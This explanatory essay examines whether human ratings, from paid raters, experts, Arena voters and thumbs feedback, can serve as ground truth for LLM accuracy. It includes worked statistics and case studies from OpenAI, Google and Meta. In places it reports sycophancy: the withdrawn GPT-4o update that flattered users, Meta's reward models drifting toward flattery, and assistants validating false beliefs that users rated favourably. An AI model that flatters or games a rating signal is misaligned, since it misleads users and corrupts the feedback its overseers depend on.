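# Human ratings as the ground truth for whether a model's answers are accurate and helpful

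## What a human rating is and what it is asked to prove

A human rating is a person's recorded judgement of an answer from a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. The person judging, called the rater, may be a user who clicks a thumbs-up, a paid worker comparing two answers, or a lawyer marking a model's legal memo.

Companies and researchers train models on human ratings, rank models by them, and consult them before releasing a new version. In each case they treat the rating as ground truth, the label that counts as correct when somebody scores a model or an automated measure. Whether a rating can serve this purpose depends first on which question the rater was answering.

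### One question, two answers

In an invented example, a user asks who was president of the United States in 2006 and when he left office. One model replies, "George W. Bush, I think. He left in January 2009, but check the exact day." Another replies, "The president of the United States in 2006 was George W. Bush. He served two full terms, taking office on January 20, 2001, and leaving office on January 20, 2008. The year 2006 fell in his second term."

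The short answer is hedged but correct, while the long one is fluent and sounds confident but gets one date wrong by a year. The correct date, January 20, 2009, appears in a model's reply printed in Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models with ratings. A rater could catch the error, but only by stopping to add two four-year terms to 2001.

The simplest human rating is thumbs feedback, the optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down that many products let users give an answer. It doesn't include the user's reason. A thumbs-down on the short answer might mean that the user thought it was wrong, found it curt, or disliked being told to check.

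A score gives a little more information. On Lambert's sample scale, 5 means "correct, clear, and notably helpful" and 1 means "incorrect or unhelpful", so a single number covers both accuracy and usefulness. The long answer doesn't clearly fit anywhere on this scale. A 2 means "partially correct but confusing or incomplete", but the long answer is partially correct while also being perfectly clear and complete.

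Raters can also choose between two answers. Some forms offer five steps, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better"; others offer eight, which leaves no middle option for a tie. *ResearchQA* (2025), a test of scholarly question answering, also gave its experts a "both bad" button. Before training, developers commonly discard how strongly the rater preferred an answer and keep only which one the rater preferred.

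An error mark records whether a response has one particular fault. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had raters answer ten yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it repeats itself, refuses a reasonable request, or is factually incorrect "regardless of what the request said". A different group of raters scored the same responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

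A correctness label records only whether something is true, and the result depends on whether it is applied to a whole answer or to each claim. The long answer as a whole is labeled "incorrect", even though four of its five claims are correct: the president, the two terms, the first date and the remark about 2006.

A rubric, finally, is a list of criteria with points attached, written before the rating starts. Suppose one awards 5 points for naming Bush, 5 for the year he left, 2 for the day he took office and 1 for further context. The short answer gets 10 and the long one 8. If the year he left were worth only 2 points, the long answer would win, 8 to 7, with every judgement unchanged. The rubric's author determines the winner here by setting the points in advance.

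The table shows what two raters might plausibly record, one who never checks the date and one who does.

| Kind of rating | Rater who does not check | Rater who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Thumb | Up for the long answer, or no click | Down for the long answer, or no click |
| Score, 1 to 5 | Short 3, long 5 | Short 4, long 2 |
| Choice between the two | Long | Short |
| Error marks | None on either | "Factually incorrect" on the long answer |
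| Correctness label | Both correct | Short correct, long incorrect |
| Rubric that states the right year | Long answer loses the points for the year | The same |

Only the last row is the same for both, because the rater gets the fact from the rubric, though somebody still had to look it up.

### Preferred, useful, true

Preference ratings record how good an answer is overall. They include thumbs up or down, overall scores and choices between answers. Correctness ratings record whether an answer, or one claim in it, is true. Rubrics and sets of error marks often mix the two, with an item on accuracy alongside items on tone and layout.

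A preference rating is easy to mistake for a judgment of correctness because it produces a winner. Lambert points out that the "chosen" answer in a training set is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the answer it was compared with. If both models had got Bush's last day wrong, a rater would still have picked one of them, and the record would look the same as if a true answer had beaten a false one.

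The two kinds of rating concern two different properties. Factual accuracy is whether the claims in an answer are true, regardless of what anyone thinks of them. The date January 20, 2008 is wrong even if many people like the sentence containing it. Judged helpfulness is how useful an answer seems to the person rating it. Raters are unlikely to be mistaken about how useful an answer seemed, but they may well be mistaken about how useful it will turn out to be. For example, a student who copied the long answer into an essay would find it less useful than it had seemed.

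The person rating an answer is often not the person who asked the question. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the work that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to judge answers to prompts that mostly came from OpenAI's customers. They acknowledged that a contractor might misread what the customer wanted. They also told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when rating answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A conscientious contractor could have picked the long answer about Bush under one instruction and the short one under the other. The researchers measured truthfulness separately from the preference ratings, with a yes-or-no mark for made-up information and with TruthfulQA, a public set of test questions.

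### Why developers ask people at all

Some tasks don't need a human rater. A multiple-choice exam has an answer key, and a program can check the final number in an arithmetic problem. Developers now train models directly on such checks where they exist. But most of what people want from a model has no answer key. *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021) illustrates this with the blog title "Recipes for success this Holiday season", and treats both an explanation of how to roast a turkey and advice on surviving the stress of travelling as valid continuations.

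Real-world results do not always show how good an answer is. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared ways to grade legal work in *JudgmentBench*. They considered using court outcomes to measure the quality of a brief but found them a poor proxy, because a strong brief can lose on bad facts and a weak one can win when the law favours its side.

Before raters took over, researchers scored open-ended text by comparing its wording with a human-written reference text. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey of such methods, calls the reference the "ground truth". The best-known score is BLEU, which came from machine translation. For runs of one word, two words, three words and so on, it computes the share of runs in the model's text that also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of those shares and applies a penalty if the model's text is too short. *The Hitchhiker's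 Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out the formula, warns that BLEU penalises valid paraphrases.

Scoring answers by word overlap can rank a false sentence above a true one. Suppose the reference is "George W. Bush left office on January 20, 2009", and a model writes the same sentence but ends it with 2008. Eight of its nine words match the reference, as do seven of its eight pairs of consecutive words, six of its seven triples and five of its six runs of four. The product of those fractions is 5/9, and its fourth root is about 0.86. There is no length penalty, so the false sentence scores 0.86 out of 1. If another model writes "His presidency ended early in 2009", which is true, it scores zero because only one word and no pairs match.

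No sensible person would grade the two sentences that way, which is most of the case for asking a person.

### What the ratings then decide

Developers can use ratings to train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, they start with a model that can already follow instructions and collect human choices between its answers. They use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters will prefer. Then the first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank answers to about 33,000 prompts. In the final stage, the reward model scored answers to 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.

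A reward model's scores predict which answers raters will prefer, and don't measure whether an answer is true. The difference between two answers' scores is the predicted log odds that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring one. If the long answer about Bush scores 2 points above the short one, the model predicts that raters would choose the long one about 88 percent of the time. Adding ten points to every score would leave these predictions unchanged, so there is no score above which answers are correct.

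Ratings also inform decisions about launching models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes testing a candidate model on a small number of users and comparing thumbs feedback, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. According to the same post, the things OpenAI weighs in training include whether answers are correct, whether they are helpful and whether users like them, each listed separately. Public leaderboards use ratings too. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and pick one or declare a tie.

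The remaining, less visible use of people's ratings is to test the automated measures that are supposed to replace them. The most common such measure today is the LLM judge, a language model that rates another model's answers. Under a widely copied instruction, which Lambert reproduces, the judge receives a question and two answers and gives a verdict of A, B or tie. Accuracy is one of six qualities the judge is supposed to consider, along with helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail. Price explains much of the appeal of LLM judges. Lambert estimates that a single human preference judgement costs about a dollar or more, and a model's costs less than a cent.

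Researchers usually test an LLM judge by comparing its judgments with people's. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes how early work established LLM judges mainly by their correlation with human "gold standard" scores. For *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of how models handle research-integrity rules, three people labelled a sample of 1,000 responses, and the majority label became the standard for the LLM judges. A table in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists each method's correlation with human labels and gives human evaluation a baseline of 1.0. That figure is set by convention rather than measured. Under this convention, an LLM judge that caught a wrong year in a long answer would score lower if the human raters had missed the error, because it disagreed with them.

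### Four premises

"Ground truth" is whatever label other answers are checked against, and almost any label can be used this way. In the benchmark from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), people supplied the ground truth for 15 of the 54 task directories. For the other 39, a model generated the labels and people calibrated them. The paper argues against this second method, but acknowledges using it because the alternative was to have no benchmark.

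"Reference label" is a narrower term for a label that somebody made with more time, expertise or evidence than an ordinary rating gets, in order to check ratings. Making one for the Bush question takes a minute with an encyclopedia. There may be no neutral reference label for the quality of a legal memo because, as Yang and colleagues argue, each method of grading is itself a definition of quality. They got round this by having a model write memos at three deliberately different levels of quality and testing which method recovered the order.

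To treat ordinary ratings as ground truth for accuracy is to skip the reference label and trust the rater. That takes four premises:

1. The rated answers represent the rest.
2. Raters agree enough for one label to mean something.
3. Raters can tell true from false.
4. The rating keeps its meaning when developers train a model to raise it.

Any one of these can fail while the other three hold. Suppose that only people who already know American history choose to rate answers about presidents. They all spot the 2008 error and agree with each other. Their ratings are excellent, but they provide very little evidence about the answers given to people who asked because they did not know.

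Raters can agree on the facts and still disagree on the label. For example, two raters look up a date and find that it is the only error among an answer's five claims. One thinks the error disqualifies the answer, while the other thinks four true claims out of five are better than a hedged answer. The label then depends on which rater gets the task.

The opposite problem, in which raters agree but are wrong, is more awkward because agreement looks like success. For example, ten raters might see a fair sample of answers and all choose the long one without checking any of them. Yang and colleagues caution that raters who agree may be responding to the same surface cues rather than to the quality they were asked to judge. Chehbouni and colleagues use measurement theory to distinguish random errors, which make a measure unreliable, from systematic errors, which make it invalid. Hiring more raters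 averages out random errors but does not correct a mistake that all the raters share.

Even ratings that meet all these criteria today may become less reliable once they are used to train a model. If a model's detailed answers happen to be its accurate ones, raters who reward detail also reward accuracy. But a model trained to score higher can learn to add detail without being accurate, and a high rating then no longer indicates accuracy as it did before. This is an example of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A well-known recent case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew for flattering users after adding thumbs feedback to the training signal.

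## How ratings are collected from paid raters, experts and public voters

Before a rater sees an answer, someone else has chosen the question, the competing answers, the instructions and the rater. Each of those choices affects what the rating can show about accuracy. OpenAI's InstructGPT is the historical template for collecting ratings, and Ouyang and colleagues described their process in enough detail to follow each stage.

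### Choosing the questions and answers

The InstructGPT researchers used prompts that customers had entered in OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out earlier versions of the model, and excluded prompts sent through finished products. They dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, took at most 200 from each user and filtered personal information out of the training set. Contractors wrote the earliest prompts themselves because people rarely sent instructions to the older GPT-3 models.

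The contractors classed 45.6 percent of the customer prompts as requests to write a piece of text, such as a story about a bear at the beach. They classed 12.4 percent as open questions and 2.6 percent as questions about a supplied text. Many of the ratings therefore probably came from tasks with few facts to check.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta selects conversations for rating from users' chats with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Software first removes private and unsafe conversations, then thins out those with similar meanings. Quotas then require that at least 10 percent of the sample be opening turns and that no character supply more than 3 percent, however popular it is. The quotas give the model more varied training material, but the average rating no longer represents the full mix of answers users saw.

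InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Since *n* answers make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, one ranking yields between 6 and 36 comparisons. These comparisons are not independent, because a contractor who misjudges one answer out of nine can get eight pairs wrong. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs together as separate examples, their reward model overfitted, meaning that it learned peculiarities of the training examples. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together. Meta filters its pairs by how much the two answers differ in length and number of emojis, so that its reward model does not learn to score answers by those features.

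### Guidelines and recruitment

OpenAI's guidelines for the final evaluation defined a truthful answer as one that contains accurate information and doesn't mislead. For instance, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should reject the premise. Raters were to put truthfulness first unless one answer was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful, and the subject was not high-stakes, as medicine and law are.

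To apply the exception to the two answers about George W. Bush, the contractor has to judge whether one wrong year among five claims makes the long answer "slightly less truthful" and whether the extra dates make it "much more helpful". A contractor who says yes to both should choose the long answer despite knowing it contains an error.

Guidelines can also have unintended effects on the model. OpenAI told contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and the researchers suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged on easy questions, such as what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. Meta's annotators, by contrast, rank responses by how engaging they are. The two questions that appear consistently on their forms are whether the response refuses a reasonable request and whether it repeats a stock phrase, neither of which concerns truth. These criteria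 may suit a fictional character, but they make the ratings poor evidence about accuracy.

OpenAI recruited raters through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive passages, ranked answers by quality, wrote replies to delicate prompts and listed the groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers aimed for at least 75 percent agreement with their own labels on the first two tasks and an average of 6 out of 7 on the written replies. Spotting a false claim could have helped a candidate on the ranking task, but no part of the test measured that skill separately.

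Choosing raters who agree with the researchers could produce a team with unusual tastes. To check for this, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second, unscreened group from the same suppliers. This group preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the screened group did. This suggests that screening did not cause the preference, though it doesn't show that either group could check facts.

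### Interface, time and the number of raters

InstructGPT contractors rated each answer on its own page, giving it an overall score from 1 to 7 and answering a set of yes-or-no questions about it. They then ranked all the answers on a final page. The form encouraged ties between answers of similar quality. Contractors could skip tasks, and OpenAI generally told them to skip those they lacked the expertise to judge.

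Meta collects ratings in two ways. In one, annotators read someone else's conversation and judge the last response. In the other, they chat with the character themselves and judge each reply as it arrives. Live chat removes one problem with paid rating, because the raters know what they wanted when they asked. But it also means that paid annotators make up the questions.

Time and access to sources matter especially for judging accuracy. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had Berkeley graduate students re-judge 160 randomly chosen comparisons that the public had already voted on. The students did not know which model had written which answer and were told to check facts carefully with tools such as a search engine. They spent an average of three to five minutes on each comparison. They agreed with the public most of the time, and the researchers attributed most of the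 additional disagreement to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. The paper calls the students experts, but time and a search engine may have helped them as much as specialist knowledge.

Many collections include attention checks, which are items with an obvious answer. For example, one of the two answers might be about a different question. These checks catch raters who click without reading, but not a rater who reads both answers about Bush carefully and never looks up the date.

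Organisers must also decide how many people rate each item. To save money, most of the InstructGPT comparisons were each judged by only one contractor. When several people rate an item, organisers usually combine their labels by majority vote, which helps only if each rater is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose raters work independently and each has a 70 percent chance of spotting a certain error. A majority vote of three raters will spot it 78 percent of the time, and a vote of five 84 percent. If each rater has only a 40 percent chance, adding raters makes the label worse, since a vote of three will spot the error 35 percent of the time and a vote of five 32 percent.

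Another rule would be to recheck an answer whenever any one of three raters marks an error. If each rater independently has a 40 percent chance of noticing the error, this rule catches it 78 percent of the time, but it also raises more false alarms. Meta uses a stricter rule when annotators judge whether a character should have produced an image. Several people review each case, and Meta keeps only the cases with high agreement. This makes the labels cleaner but removes the hard cases from the data.

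### Public voting

Arena lets visitors ask any question they like and compare answers from anonymous models. They can pick an answer, declare a tie or vote "both are bad", and the site reveals the models' names only after they vote. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over scores because they saw no practical way to make a large crowd apply the same grading scale. Arena had collected more than 3 million votes by the time *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of its rankings, appeared in 2025.

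Arena's questions are varied. Chiang and colleagues sorted them into 600 topics, and the largest made up only 1 percent of the total. The voters may be less varied, since the team expected them to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. Because visitors bring their own questions, each comparison normally gets a single vote. Arena combines votes by model, so the averages can compare two models reliably even if many individual votes are careless.

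To find suspicious voters, Chiang and colleagues compared each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. They tested the method on 25 users they had picked out for repetitive or meaningless prompts and on 25 ordinary users. At the stricter of two settings, it caught 13 of the first group and wrongly flagged one of the second. Because the method detects unusual votes, it could in principle also flag a voter who checks facts when nobody else does.

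### From votes to scores

Arena turns its votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. Each language model gets one score, and the gap between two models' scores predicts votes in the same way as the gap between two answers' scores from a reward model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Here *a* and *b* are the scores of models A and B. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. The gap between the scores, *a* − *b*, is the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins. If A wins 70 percent of its votes against B, the odds are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33 to 1, and the gap is about 0.85.

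Leaderboards usually convert this gap to a scale used for chess ratings, on which 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one. One Bradley-Terry unit equals 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, or about 174 points, so a 70 percent win rate corresponds to a lead of about 147 points. A model that is 10 points ahead wins only about 51.4 percent of the time.

The scores also predict results for pairs of models that voters have never compared. If A beats B 70 percent of the time and B beats C 70 percent of the time, the two score gaps add up to 1.69, so A should beat C about 84 percent of the time. But voters might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and then no set of scores can fit all three preferences.

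A program calculates the scores by finding the values that make the recorded votes most probable, with one model's score fixed at zero as a reference point. Arena favours pairs where another vote would reduce the uncertainty most, so the calculation gives less weight to each vote on a pair that is shown often. In a simulation by Chiang and colleagues, estimating win rates to a set precision took 4,400 votes with this method and 6,800 with random selection. The saving was much smaller for the scores, which took 16,400 votes instead of 17,200.

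The voters' reasons don't affect this arithmetic. If 70 of 100 voters choose a model's answers, the model gets a lead of 0.85, whether those voters simply preferred longer answers or checked every claim.

### What each design can find out

| Design | What it can find out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute score | Whether raters find an answer acceptable | Whether the raters' standard has moved |
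| Choice between two answers | Small differences in preference | Whether either answer is any good |
| List of errors | Which listed faults occur, and how often | Faults that are missing from the list or that raters do not notice |
| Expert rubric | Whether an answer meets criteria that an expert chose | Errors and merits that the expert did not foresee |

Arena's buttons allow a comparison of absolute and relative ratings, because "both are bad" is an absolute verdict while a vote for one answer is relative. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models whose versions never changed. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1 percent of the total, and their share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. In 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's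 share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

Chen and colleagues explain this with a simple model of a voter, who rejects both answers if neither reaches some threshold and otherwise picks the better one. As people get used to better models, their threshold rises, but they can still tell which of two answers they prefer. The rise in rejections also appeared among votes from the same network address, so a change in who was voting doesn't account for all of it. It remained when the researchers used labels for difficulty and subject to check whether harder questions were responsible. They didn't have the text of the questions or answers, so they couldn't tell whether voters had begun to notice false claims or simply wanted more.

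The drift is a serious problem for comparing scores across years, but researchers can partly correct for it by having raters judge a fixed set of old answers alongside the new ones. The change in the old answers' ratings shows how far the standard has moved. When Chen and colleagues corrected each model's trend using only votes on other models, the average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

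Having raters check answers against a list of errors provides information that preferences can't. In the InstructGPT evaluation, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85 percent of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how often either model made things up. Contractors also marked yes or no for each error on a list. On tasks such as summaries, where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT models invented information in 21 percent of cases and GPT-3 in 41 percent. Raters had the source text, which makes this kind of error easier to catch than a wrong historical date. Several other faults on the list were too rare to show a significant difference between the models.

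Rubrics let experts contribute without rating every answer themselves. For HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, physicians wrote the criteria. Someone with less knowledge can apply criteria that are specific enough. For example, a rater needs no knowledge of history to check whether an answer "states that Bush left office in January 2009", but checking whether it "contains no factual errors" takes as much knowledge as an ordinary correctness rating. However, a rubric made only of specific items will miss an invented claim about, say, Bush's vice president unless one of the items covers that subject.

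### Conditions in Google's rating workforce

All of these designs depend on raters having enough time and knowledge to complete the form properly, which reporting on Google's contractors gives reason to doubt. When Google's chatbot was still called Bard, Bloomberg saw documents with deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. According to the passage OSnews quotes, workers without specific expertise also assessed answers about medication doses and state laws. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* cites the same report in stating that some contractors earned as little as $14 an hour.

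Accounts from 2024 describe an even faster pace. In The Christian Science Monitor's *These English PhDs helped train Google's AI bot*, a woman who had worked on Gemini, Bard's successor, through the contractor GlobalLogic said that she and a team of four got through 12,000 queries in four days. If four people shared the queries equally over eight-hour days, each query got about 38 seconds. The Berkeley students took five to eight times as long over a single comparison. Another former worker alleged that Reddit comments and YouTube videos had counted as valid sources. If so, even raters who checked a claim may have relied on an unreliable source. GlobalLogic did not respond to the newspaper's interview request.

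Google's guidelines for people rating Gemini's answers changed in December 2024, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Under the earlier guidelines, raters were to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise in, for example, coding or mathematics. Under the new ones, they were not to skip prompts that needed specialised knowledge, but to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked expertise.

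Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings help measure its systems in aggregate but do not directly affect its algorithms. That is a fair defence of asking a non-specialist whether a medical answer is well laid out, but only if whoever uses the ratings keeps the notes attached. Without them, users of the ratings can't distinguish a doctor's high score from one given by someone who understood only the formatting.

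*Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) recounts a WIRED investigation which found that Google began building a team of more specialised "super raters" with advanced degrees in 2023. More than 200 contract raters on Google's AI projects lost their jobs without warning in 2025. Earlier that year, Fortune (2025) reported a complaint that GlobalLogic was illegally silencing raters about their pay and conditions. None of these outlets measured how accurate the ratings were, and much of the evidence comes from workers in dispute with their employers. Still, a rater who has less than a minute per item and doesn't know the subject has little chance of finding an error that sounds plausible.

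### Raters who use AI

Workers under this kind of pressure can save time by asking a chatbot. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) reran a task that asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise the abstracts of research papers. They estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model, based on keystrokes and a program that recognises machine-written text.

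That estimate concerns writing, and the researchers warned that it might not apply to tasks less suited to language models. Clicking on the better of two answers takes so little effort that a chatbot may save no time. Workers are probably more tempted to use one when a form asks for a written explanation or, as at Meta, a rewritten response. Copying a chatbot's choice would be harder to detect than copying its writing, because a click leaves no text to analyse and a worker can consult the chatbot on another device.

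Using a chatbot does not necessarily make a rating worse. A rater who asks a chatbot when Bush left office, and then confirms the date in an encyclopedia, will do better than a rater who checks nothing. But if the rater simply copies the chatbot's verdict, the label the researcher paid for records a language model's judgement rather than a human's. An LLM judge tested against such labels could then score well partly because it agrees with another language model.

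## What a thumbs-up records: who clicks, when and why

Users who rate answers inside a product have some advantages over hired raters. They wrote the question, they know what they wanted from the answer, and nobody is timing them. If their ratings also accurately reflected the quality of all the answers, a company could measure that quality at almost no cost.

Thumbs feedback differs from commissioned ratings in ways that make it unlikely to give a fair picture of a model's answers. An organiser who commissions ratings chooses who judges which answers, whereas users decide for themselves whether to rate an answer. They normally see only one answer, so they have nothing to compare it with. They also have a stake in the answer, which may finish their homework or tell them they were right in an argument, and they usually haven't checked it.

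Clicks can also be very rare. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1 percent of messages on Meta's general chatbot receive a heart-shaped "Love" reaction. With millions of users, that is still plenty of data, but the few who click may differ from everyone else.

### How 90 percent accuracy becomes a 96 percent score

The numbers in this example are invented. A chatbot gives 100,000 answers, of which 10 percent are wrong, and users notice a fifth of the errors. They give a thumbs-down to 2 percent of the errors they notice and a thumbs-up to 1 percent of all other answers, including the errors they missed.

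| Answers | Number | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90,000 | 900 | 0 |
| Wrong, and the user did not notice | 8,000 | 80 | 0 |
| Wrong, and the user noticed | 2,000 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 100,000 | 980 | 40 |

The company sees 980 thumbs up and 40 thumbs down, so the chatbot scores 96 percent even though it is right 90 percent of the time. Of the 120 wrong answers that received any rating, 80, or two thirds, got a thumbs-up.

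Most of the gap between 96 and 90 comes from unnoticed errors rather than from who clicks. If every user had rated every answer, the score would have been 98 percent. Users who notice an error are twice as likely to click, and this pulls the score down to 96, which happens to be closer to the truth. The relationship is simple:

odds of a thumbs-up = (satisfied users / dissatisfied users) × (click rate when satisfied / click rate when dissatisfied)

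Here that is 49 × ½, or 24.5 to 1. If dissatisfied users clicked 5.4 percent of the time instead of 2, the score would be 90 percent and would match the accuracy by coincidence. If they clicked 20 percent of the time, it would be 71 percent. The company can't distinguish these situations using the thumbs alone, because it sees only the product of the two ratios.

Collecting more ratings wouldn't correct the estimate. With 1,020 ratings, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.2 points either side of 96 percent, a range that already excludes the right answer. Ten times as many ratings would shrink the margin to about 0.4 points, but the range would still be centred on 96 percent.

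Statisticians call data like this "missing not at random" because whether a rating exists depends on the very quality being estimated. The resulting error can go in either direction, so a company that knows only that its ratings are biased can't tell whether to adjust its score up or down. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) holds that users leave feedback far more often because something broke than because something delighted them. It cites, second-hand, a deployed system whose raw feedback put quality at 34 percent when the corrected figure was 83 percent. By the formula above, dissatisfied users would have to be about nine and a half times as likely to click as satisfied ones to produce that gap.

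*Correcting Selection Bias* builds on the classic remedy, post-stratification. An analyst sorts the answers into groups, estimates quality within each group, and averages the estimates, weighting each group by its true share of traffic. Suppose that half of a product's answers are computer code and half are casual chat. Code gets 100 ratings, 60 of them thumbs-up, and chat gets 900, 855 of them thumbs-up. The pooled score is 91.5 percent, mostly because most of the ratings are for chat. Weighting the two groups equally, to match their shares of traffic, lowers the score to 77.5 percent.

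This corrects for chat users clicking more often than programmers, but not for annoyed programmers clicking more often than contented ones, unless the analyst can also estimate that difference. Even a perfect correction would recover only the share of users who were satisfied, which is 98 percent in the invented example.

### What Meta learned from thumbs in social chat

In their work on Meta's AI characters, Nie and colleagues used paid annotators but also tried to learn from what users did. They tested five signals: whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, a "love" emoji, a thumbs-up emoji, a thumbs-down emoji, and written feedback on a response. For most of these, they trained a model to read a conversation and a response and predict whether the signal would occur. They then used the predicted probability to score responses that no user had seen.

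Only two signals, continuing the conversation and giving a thumbs-up, performed consistently enough to keep. In a small study, scores based on them correlated highly with those of the reward model Meta had trained on annotators' choices. This is weaker evidence that thumbs work than it first appears, because the researchers found four biases in what a high thumbs score rewarded.

The first is that users often gave no reaction to an early clarifying question and saved their thumbs-up for the concrete answer that followed. The prediction model therefore scored long answers above clarifying questions, even though a question may have made the good answer possible. This could matter a great deal for factual accuracy. If a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child, the right reply may be to ask what the child weighs, but few people would give that question a thumbs-up.

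Timing also distorted the ends of conversations. Users usually gave their thumbs-up as they were leaving, when thanks and good nights are common, so the score favoured flattery. Nie and colleagues link this to the sycophancy that OpenAI reported in ChatGPT.

The share of thumbs that were up also varied widely between tasks, such as romantic role-play and making images. Suppose 95 percent of the thumbs on romantic role-play are up but only 70 percent of those on images. A model could then predict thumbs quite well just by recognising the task. It would score a dull romantic reply above an excellent picture, and checking how well it predicted thumbs overall would not reveal this.

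Finally, earlier turns affected the rating. A user who loved the fifth reply may still be in a good mood when rating the sixth. The prediction models gave too much weight to signs that the user was already satisfied and too little to the quality of the response being scored.

A failed release also contributed to the team's caution. Meta tested each new version on randomly assigned users for seven days and measured breadth, which is how regularly people used the characters, and depth, which is how much they used them if they used them at all. Version 11 had raised breadth by 4.47 percent and depth by 18.2 percent. Version 12 raised breadth by 0.05 percent and lowered depth by 2.9 percent.

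Before its release, version 12 had a win rate of 70.7 percent against the previous version, according to a reward model trained on user conversations. That was above the 50 to 65 percent usual for successful versions, but the corresponding figure on internal test conversations was only 43.7 percent. Nie and colleagues blame overfitting, saying that training had pushed the chat model towards kinds of responses on which the reward model was unreliable. Emoji use had also risen sharply. The researchers now treat a win rate above 65 percent as a warning sign.

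Version 12 is weaker evidence against thumbs than it may seem, because the scores that misled the team came from reward models trained on annotators' choices. The failure shows that any predicted score can mislead developers who optimize heavily for it. The four biases gave Meta reason to expect worse from a score based on thumbs.

Meta therefore gave thumbs a more limited role, in building part of its training set. A model writes several candidate responses to a user's message, a reward model ranks them, and the best one goes into the set if its score is high enough. The predicted chances of a thumbs-up and of the user continuing contribute to the ranking, but Meta does not use them as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. Ranking limits the damage a biased score can do, because the score can only affect the choice among responses that an existing model has already written. The score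 is still biased, so if the candidates include a clarifying question and a confident guess, the guess will get the higher thumbs score.

All of this comes from a product built for entertainment and companionship, which Meta judged by engagement. On a messaging app, a thumbs-up can also mean "OK". The farewell problem is probably milder in a tool for fixing spreadsheets. The neglect of clarifying questions seems likely to carry over, since people using a work tool also want the finished answer.

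### Ratings of conversations that mislead

Claude, Anthropic's assistant, is a better test of whether these worries extend beyond social chat, because about 40 percent of its consumer conversations concern software development. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations that could leave users worse at running their own lives. They looked for three risks, which they called "disempowerment potential": that the user would come to believe something false, adopt the assistant's moral judgements in place of their own, or hand over personal decisions to it.

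The researchers used language models to read the conversations, partly to protect users' privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with no plausible relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each risk. For the risk of false belief, failing to correct a minor mistake counts as mild, validating a questionable belief as moderate, and confirming a delusion or inventing information as severe.

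When the team compared the model's grades with people's, more than 95 percent were within one level. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because it counts a "moderate" from the model and a "mild" from a person as a match, and the analysis of thumbs divides conversations between those two levels. The first filter kept almost 90 percent of the conversations that people had graded moderate or severe on any measure.

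Sharma and colleagues applied this method to more than 500,000 conversations that users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three risks, the moderate and severe cases had a higher share of thumbs up than rated conversations overall. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it doesn't merely reflect generous ratings for, say, relationship advice.

A risk may never turn into harm, so the team separately identified conversations with signs that harm had already happened. For example, some users had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others had adopted a conspiracy theory and acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting the supposed conspirators.

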